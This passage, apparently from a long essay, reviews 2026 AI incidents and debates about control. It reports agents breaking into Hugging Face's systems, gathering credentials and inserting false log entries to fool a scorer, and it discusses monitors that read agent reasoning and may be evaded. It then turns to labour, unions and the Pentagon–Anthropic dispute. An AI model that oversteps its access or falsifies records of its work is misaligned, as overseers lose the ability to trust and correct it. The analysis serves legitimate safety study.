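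Some agents at AISI misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so impossible tasks don't fully explain the misbehavior. The trouble at OpenAI also wasn't confined to one model. According to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a different internal model, related to but distinct from the later Astra, took part in the break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

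This misalignment is plainer than the kind in stories about hostile machines. Anthropic saw no sign of a model with its own goal, and OpenAI's agents pursued the score OpenAI had told them to pursue, though some drifted into gathering access and credentials for the group. The agents gave too little weight to how they got the score.

The sociologist Charles Perrow offers a third explanation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that very complex systems will have "normal accidents", which even flawless management can't prevent, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies this to the Hugging Face attack. A service for installing software became a message board, and an attempt to fix an outage also erased evidence. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization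 of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* takes a related approach from safety engineering, treating an AI system and the organisation around it as one structure of controls and looking for where that structure failed. At OpenAI, one such place was between the team that saw the message board in May and the managers who handled the outage in July.

The foundation compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that got out of control and disabled about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. The people who stopped it were mostly strangers who improvised overnight. Five weeks later the United States announced a team of four part-time workers to coordinate responses to such emergencies, but a working international network of such teams did not exist until about 2005. The foundation wants governments and companies to build the equivalent for AI agents more quickly, and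 it warns against banning whole categories of experiment.

Perrow concluded instead that some technologies might be worth redesigning or abandoning because their accidents were inevitable. His theory also fits the Hugging Face attack imperfectly, since it concerns accidents that good management can't prevent, whereas OpenAI had a monitoring system that it hadn't switched on.

A clearer example of a normal accident may come from ordinary use, in a case where the agent had no reason to cheat. The Indian Express' *AI’s real danger is not the future* describes how Claude Code, clearing temporary files for a heritage project in Bengaluru, issued a faulty command that began deleting the project's records. When the agent finally detected the deletion and tried to stop it, a safety system blocked it twice, which made the damage worse. The project lost about 15 percent of its records, including photographs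 of inscriptions and temples.

OpenAI could have protected Hugging Face by training the model to give up on impossible tasks, which would have left it no reason to leave, or by monitoring it live, which might have caught even a badly trained model in time. The argument over causes therefore matters mostly for deciding what companies and governments should fund next.

### What Kapoor and Narayanan changed their minds about

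Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded to the incidents on 14 September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, where they looked for a middle position between the security specialists and the safety researchers.

They concede that their original essay focused on harm from models in widespread use and paid too little attention to what could go wrong while companies were still developing and testing them. They also concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how uneven AI's abilities are and therefore how fast a single ability, such as hacking, could improve.

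The second concession weakens their argument the most, because they had relied on companies' self-interest. In July, outsiders suffered much of the damage, and OpenAI's customers noticed nothing.

Kapoor and Narayanan think other parts of their view have held up, including their prediction that dangerous behaviour would appear in small ways before it could do serious damage. The agents were still far from causing a disaster, they were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely to fairly minor harm. Kapoor and Narayanan credit safety researchers with keeping pressure on companies. They also reject the assumption that an agent acting outside its orders is inherently catastrophic. They would rather identify particular dangers, such as hacking, biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each.

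They see the incidents as mainly a security problem but don't think old security methods are enough. By "control" they mean security designed for AI agents, which limits what an agent can do even if it misbehaves. They say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that an extra dollar spent on control will probably do more good than one spent on alignment. They think the money should go to research on controlling more capable agents, turning existing research into tools that companies can use, and reorganising companies so that staff actually use them. They also think standards for how AI companies govern themselves are an important way to curb the industry's "move fast and break things" habits.

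This is sensible because a company can install monitoring this year, while nobody knows how long it would take to train an agent that can be trusted alone with a hacking task. Control also works when the cause of the misbehaviour is unclear, as it still is here.

They also want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do. Like the fine on the two insurers, liability would work only if companies had to pay enough. As an invented example, suppose monitoring a series of tests costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a break-in from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. A company that cared only about its expected costs would pay for the monitoring only if a break-in would cost it more than about $44 million. Victims who lost a few hundred database records may struggle to claim that much. Standards avoid this problem because a regulator can enforce them before anyone gets hurt.

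Liability also requires someone to find out who did the damage. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it. The two organisations that Anthropic reached didn't know about the break-ins until the company told them. Under strict liability, a less scrupulous company might choose not to search its records. A duty to report incidents would help, though The Next Web doubts that Europe's reporting rules cover an unreleased model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

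### What safety researchers say in reply

Investigators agree with Kapoor and Narayanan that OpenAI's security was poor. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Each new model is better at finding flaws in software, which is what the barriers around it are made of.

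Their second worry is about monitoring. OpenAI's monitors largely read the reasoning that agents write before they act, and safety researchers expect agents to learn to reason covertly. So far this hasn't happened on any significant scale. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were very interested in altering the record of their actions but seemed unconcerned about who read their reasoning. This may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on that reasoning. If so, the monitors depend on a training decision that a company under pressure could reverse.

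The two sides also disagree about what the agents' clumsiness means. At least 20 percent of the agents in the investigators' sample showed clear interest in tampering with their records, and about 7 percent managed to insert false entries. All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents wanted to fool the scorer rather than people. Kapoor and Narayanan think this shows that warning signs appear early. A sceptic can answer that investigators find only the tampering that fails. Wijk and colleagues can't rule this out, but they argue that the gap between a crude test and perfect concealment is large, so they would have expected to see some cases in between. That is a good reason to believe the agents of July 2026 hid little, but it doesn't show whether later agents will hide more.

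The investigation itself points to a harder problem for control. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and nobody could have read them all by hand in six days. They relied instead on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had taken part in the attack. Its summaries contained mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them deliberately. Control at this scale depends on trustworthy AI monitors, and making them trustworthy is itself an alignment problem.

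Safety researchers also want to know why the agents behaved as they did, which was outside the investigators' brief. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that outsiders would have to run the models themselves, interview staff, search the training data and perhaps retrain models without parts of it to see whether the behaviour disappears. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model after the attack, and says that even its own researchers can't use it. This was prudent, but nobody can test the competing explanations on the model while it remains inaccessible.

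### What later incidents could show

A rise in the number of incidents would not by itself show that agents are breaking limits more often, because companies are running more agents and looking harder for incidents. Rates are more useful, but only when comparing similar tests. Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500, while AISI found unauthorised actions in one run in 12. The difference is largely because AISI's agents had a hard task and an open internet connection.

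Kapoor and Narayanan would be right to favour control if companies that isolate and monitor their agents had few incidents even as models improved, and if the remaining incidents came from skipped precautions. The September incident that led OpenAI to pause again is mixed evidence. It began with a configuration error, an ordinary lapse, but happened after the company had spent weeks tightening its security.

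The alignment explanation would gain support if agents broke limits when they had a solvable task, clear instructions and all the usual safeguards on. Agents that hid their actions from people, and not only from an automated scorer, would be stronger evidence. Researchers could test this without waiting for accidents by putting each new model in the same staged situation and recording whether it stops when it learns that its target is real. Anthropic's newest model stopped, which is encouraging, but it did so in a single run.

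If Perrow's theory applies, accidents should continue even at careful companies, and some should start in the safeguards themselves, as the losses in Bengaluru partly did. Investigators would find that each component had worked as designed. Each added safeguard would then help less, and the case for simpler systems, or for giving agents less to do, would get stronger.

Whether human choice keeps AI under control depends at least as much on how quickly people regain control as on why they lost it. OpenAI now expects its staff to halt an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. If later incidents end that quickly, people can keep control even of agents that sometimes misbehave, but the companies are not in control of what they are testing if victims keep discovering incidents before they do, as Hugging Face did.

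## Who makes the choices about AI

Even if AI companies regained full control of their agents, that control would belong to a few companies. Christopher Pissarides, a labour economist and Nobel laureate, writes in Project Syndicate's *Should Workers Fear AI?* that people invented AI and "can control its development and uses". But he acknowledges that most people have no direct control over where AI is going, and that their jobs could be at risk if competitors gain a decisive advantage from it.

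He replies that people are still not powerless, and that mechanisation has never reduced the supply of jobs. But a clerk could keep her job for life without ever having a say over the software that sets her hours. How much say she has depends on what she can do when she dislikes a decision, and workers, voters, governments and suppliers can object in very different ways.

### Power and the direction of technology

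In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that people can usually develop a technology in several directions. The direction chosen tends to follow the vision and interests of whoever has the most power, including the power to persuade.

One of their cases is the French attempt to build the Panama Canal. Ferdinand de Lesseps was famous for the Suez Canal, which has no locks, and in 1879 he persuaded a congress in Paris to back a canal without locks in Panama. One engineer at the congress proposed locks and an artificial lake, but Lesseps had the greater reputation. The labourers, many of them from Jamaica, had no say. About 22,000 people died, mostly of disease, and the company collapsed in 1889. The Americans later finished the canal with locks.

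The case shows how a famous man can get his vision adopted over better advice. It is weaker evidence that powerful people can keep a technology on a bad course, because Lesseps failed to dig the canal he had promised. An employer who replaces staff with software that works will not face that obstacle.

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) applies the argument to AI. Its authors imagine three tools for aircraft mechanics, who need training and federal certification and earn a median of $79,000 a year in the United States. One of the three gives such detailed instructions that "any kid with a screwdriver" could follow them. Another suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, fills in the paperwork and creates practice cases. Both keep a person beside the aircraft, but only the second keeps the mechanic's training valuable.

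They give two reasons why companies build too few tools that assist skilled workers. Leading firms expect to earn more by automating expertise than by making it more valuable, and AI researchers' highest goal is to build machines that exceed all human abilities. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) says that whether AI automates a task or collaborates on it depends on its design and on "how someone chooses to use it", a choice the airline makes in the aircraft example.

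### Building AI that people can work with

In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), Unger, an economist at Stanford, and Narayanan argue that too much AI research goes into automation. They accept that automation is sometimes good and that some people resist it out of narrow self-interest. They blame the culture of computer science as well as economic incentives, and say the dominant programme in Silicon Valley assumes that AI has an internal logic that favours automation.

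They want researchers to build what they call white-box agents, which would show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties so that a person could step in partway through. Researchers usually judge an agent by its final output, partly because they have no record of how people do the work. An AI system trained on a thousand Renaissance paintings, without the sketches and revisions behind them, might produce a similar painting but couldn't explain the steps.

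Software is the exception, because programmers have published detailed records of their changes. Unger and Narayanan say that if open-source software had never existed, coding agents might have learned to produce finished programs in machine code, which engineers can't easily read or edit. They think such agents would have replaced engineers instead of amplifying their abilities.

They also want faster agents, because working with a colleague who leaves the room for twenty minutes after every question is at best delegation, not conversation. They hope to change the direction of AI from the bottom up, through the market, and say a small but growing number of businesses are interested after disappointing attempts at automation.

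White-box agents need the same data as agents that replace workers, which is a problem for the plan. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies are already recording how people work, often to automate that work, and they give Meta's study of its own employees as an example. A lawyer whose employer records how she prepares a case can't tell whether the data will be used to build a tool that assists her or one that replaces her.

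### Whether such tools can compete

Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems that fully replace workers to be "far more competitive" than tools that assist them, because human effort limits what an assisted worker can produce. Acemoglu and his co-authors answer that an automatic system has to be nearly flawless, while a tool like a stethoscope is useful even though it doesn't always lead to the right diagnosis.

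Suppose a claims assessor costs $40 an hour and uses an AI assistant that costs $2 an hour. She settles six claims an hour, at $7 a claim. Full automation costs $1 a claim, but in one claim in 100 it makes a $1,000 mistake that she would have caught. Those mistakes raise its average cost to $11 a claim, so the assessor is cheaper. If the error rate halves, automation costs $6 a claim and becomes the cheaper option. Making her assistant free wouldn't save her job then, because her wage alone comes to $6.67 a claim.

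The result also depends on who pays for the mistakes. If customers bear half the cost, automation costs the insurer only $6 a claim at the original error rate, and the insurer will dismiss the assessor even though she is still the better choice overall. Legislators who decide how much an insurer owes its customers therefore also help decide which kind of AI insurers adopt.

Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, argues that no design can guarantee that workers will benefit, because the effect depends on how much more of a product people buy when it gets cheaper. Fertiliser doesn't take over any farming task, but it reduced the need for farm workers because people don't eat much more when food is cheap. Cash machines took over part of a bank teller's job, yet teller employment fell only later, when mobile banking gave customers less reason to visit a branch.

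This is a good argument against certifying individual tools as pro-worker. It is weaker against measures that change employers' incentives, such as taxing labour and software equally. Tadepalli considers equal taxation coherent but would call it redistribution. *Steering Technological Progress*, a theoretical paper, finds that steering innovation towards workers is more worthwhile where the social safety net is inefficient.

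AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) objects that technology's effects on jobs come from millions of decisions by businesses and entrepreneurs, which no federal plan could neatly direct. That may be so, but it means that employers, rather than their employees, make most of the choices.

### What two unions secured

American film and television writers won limits on AI after striking for nearly five months in 2023. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024 and ratified a six-year contract the following February.

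| Clause | What it secured | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| **Writers: AI output doesn't count as source material** | A studio can't use a chatbot's draft to reduce a writer's credit or pay | Studios can still experiment with AI |
| **Writers: no compulsory use** | A studio can't require a writer to use AI | A writer who wants to use it needs the studio's consent |
| **Writers: disclosure** | A studio must tell writers if material it gives them includes AI output | Writers depend on the studio to know and to be honest |
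| **Dockworkers: no full automation** | Employers can't bring in equipment that works without people | Partly automated cranes are allowed |
| **Dockworkers: staffing** | New partly automated cranes come with union jobs | A port could still move more containers per worker |

The writers did not settle whether studios may train AI on their scripts and reserved the right to challenge the practice later. The dockworkers' ban is stricter, but it applies only to the ports their contract covers. Some terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach, where dockworkers belong to a different union, are already automated.

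Both unions had unusual power. Studios ran short of scripts, and a long port strike would have disrupted much of the country's trade. Donald Trump, who was about to become president, also publicly supported the dockworkers. By contrast, The Irish Times' *Let’s not write people off as ‘AI losers’* (2023) says that the Luddites asked for minimum wages, labour standards and a tax on machine owners to support the unemployed, but lacked the power to get them.

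Only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union. The country's largest union federation called for "worker-centered" AI in October 2025, according to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025), but most workers have no union contract that could include such terms. In *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, the Economic Policy Institute therefore calls on Congress to make it easier to form unions, so that most workers can bargain over how their employers use AI.

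Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that workers lose economic and political bargaining power as machines become better substitutes for them, whereas people whom AI assists "retain the power to insist on a share of the value created". A union that waits to bargain until employers can manage without its members will therefore have little leverage.

### What the public wants

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and published the results in April 2025. Fifty-nine percent said they had little or no control over whether AI plays a part in their lives, and 55 percent wanted more control over how it is used in their lives. Pew put the same questions to 1,013 AI experts, of whom 46 percent said they had little or no control and 57 percent wanted more. When Pew surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025, about six in ten wanted more control.

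The experts' dissatisfaction with their influence over AI is the most surprising finding, since they work on the technology. It suggests that understanding AI doesn't give a person much say over how a bank or an employer uses it.

The survey questions were about respondents' own lives, so the answers don't show how much say people want over AI in the army or in other people's workplaces. Respondents also didn't have to give anything up to ask for more control, so a better question would be whether people would accept higher prices or slower service to get it.

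The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that in a Pew survey, 40 percent of Americans expected AI to affect society negatively and 16 percent positively, while 63 percent said it was advancing too quickly. Many people in the industry agreed and signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, but they can slow their own work. Most of the 63 percent can only vote, complain or stop using a product, and they can't opt out of an AI system that a landlord or insurer uses on them.

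Voters can influence AI through laws, such as those that Europe, New York and California have passed. But voters also judge candidates on taxes, crime and health care, so a candidate can win without public support for their position on AI.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A company that supplies AI can refuse to allow uses it dislikes, even by a government. The US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful uses". According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and negotiations failed. On 3 March 2026 the department barred Anthropic from its supply chain as a security risk, and Anthropic sued.

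Two courts reached different conclusions under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she called the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation". Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that, under her ruling, the department could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic outside the disputed contract for refusing its terms and criticising it in public.

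On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the reasoning. According to the department's evidence, Claude had refused to answer some questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that the model might fail to cooperate during a military operation. They also said the law didn't require the supplier to have bad intentions, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

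According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority also found that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, and that its public statements about AI safety played no part. The department has since stopped using Anthropic's products. Anthropic could still ask the full appeals court or the Supreme Court to take the case.

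Anthropic kept its terms but lost the Pentagon as a customer, and it may not have prevented either use, since the Pentagon can buy from another supplier. Other suppliers now know what could happen to them if they refuse. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that the government may be able to use the same power against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

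The democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters elect the government and can remove it, while nobody outside Anthropic chose the company's leaders. The argument against it is that a company is entitled to decide what it will help with, and that "all lawful uses" can include a great deal if lawmakers haven't yet addressed what the technology can do.

Under either argument, the public would have no direct say over surveillance or autonomous weapons, but Congress could give it one. If Congress banned fully autonomous weapons, a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude them no matter which company supplied the software.

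### Refusing to call AI normal

In a November 2026 talk on AI in education, the writer Audrey Watters criticised the most developed version of the choice view for neglecting power. Watters (2026) argues in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* that calling AI "normal" places it in a long line of ordinary technologies that supposedly lead to progress, and so leads people to accept it. She is equally critical of those who predict that AI will destroy humanity, because their story leaves people no way to respond. She thinks both stories encourage people to surrender to something they can still refuse.

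Watters relies on *Forces of Production*, the historian David Noble's study of automation in America after the Second World War. Noble argued that engineers weren't neutral servants of progress, because to keep working they had to anticipate what company owners and government agencies wanted.

His main case was the machine tool, which cuts metal into parts. It could be automated by recording a machinist's movements as he made a part once and then repeating them, or by numerical control, in which programmers wrote the instructions away from the factory floor. The US Air Force paid for much of the development of numerical control, and managers liked it partly because it promised to make them less dependent on machinists. But numerical control could also produce complicated aircraft parts that were very hard to cut by hand, so power doesn't fully explain its success.

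Watters is somewhat unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, as she partly admits, because they also reject technological determinism. She also says that AI still doesn't work as advertised, which is hard to defend when AI systems can write software or break into computer networks.

People can have reasons to refuse AI even when it works well. A school could turn down software that marks essays accurately because it wants teachers to know how their pupils think. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in detail how slowly organisations adopt a technology, but say less about who within an organisation can refuse it. If the head teacher buys the software, the school has made a choice, but the teachers and pupils may have had no part in it.

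### Control by many people or by a few

If a dozen executives and officials could decide what AI does, enforce their decisions and reverse them, AI would be under human control but not social control. Broad social control requires that the people affected by a decision can find out about it, object to it and sometimes win, even when those in charge would rather ignore them. It doesn't require everyone to vote on every system, just as patients don't vote on each new medicine.

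Suppose a city's hospitals want to let software read scans on its own. If hospital managers and the supplier decide this in a private contract, only a few people control the decision. More people share control if the plan is public, radiologists can bargain over it, patients can appeal against a wrong diagnosis, and voters can replace the officials who approved it. Either process could end with the hospitals using the software, so the outcome alone doesn't show who controlled the decision.

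One test of a limit on AI is whether it survives when a single organisation changes its policy. Anthropic's limits on military use applied only to its own products, and the company could have dropped them. A law that binds every supplier is more durable, provided the government obeys it and courts can force the government to comply.

A second test is whose preferences prevail when the public and powerful groups disagree. In 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page applied this test to 1,779 proposed changes to American policy. They found that the views of average citizens had almost no independent effect once they accounted for what rich people and organised interest groups wanted. Critics replied that the middle class and the rich agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals, so average citizens often got what they wanted anyway. Researchers could apply the same test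 to AI, counting only the proposals on which the public and the industry disagree.

Broad control of AI would also have to last even if employers needed people less. Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, describes hypothetical companies in which human involvement only slows the business down. The owners would have a strong incentive to let AI run these companies, and either a few people would hold extraordinary power or nobody would. Workers couldn't threaten such a company with a strike, though citizens might still have votes and legal rights.

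The dockworkers' contract expires in September 2030. Their bargaining power in the next negotiation will depend on how much the ports still need them and, if they are no longer needed, on how many politicians are willing to take their side.
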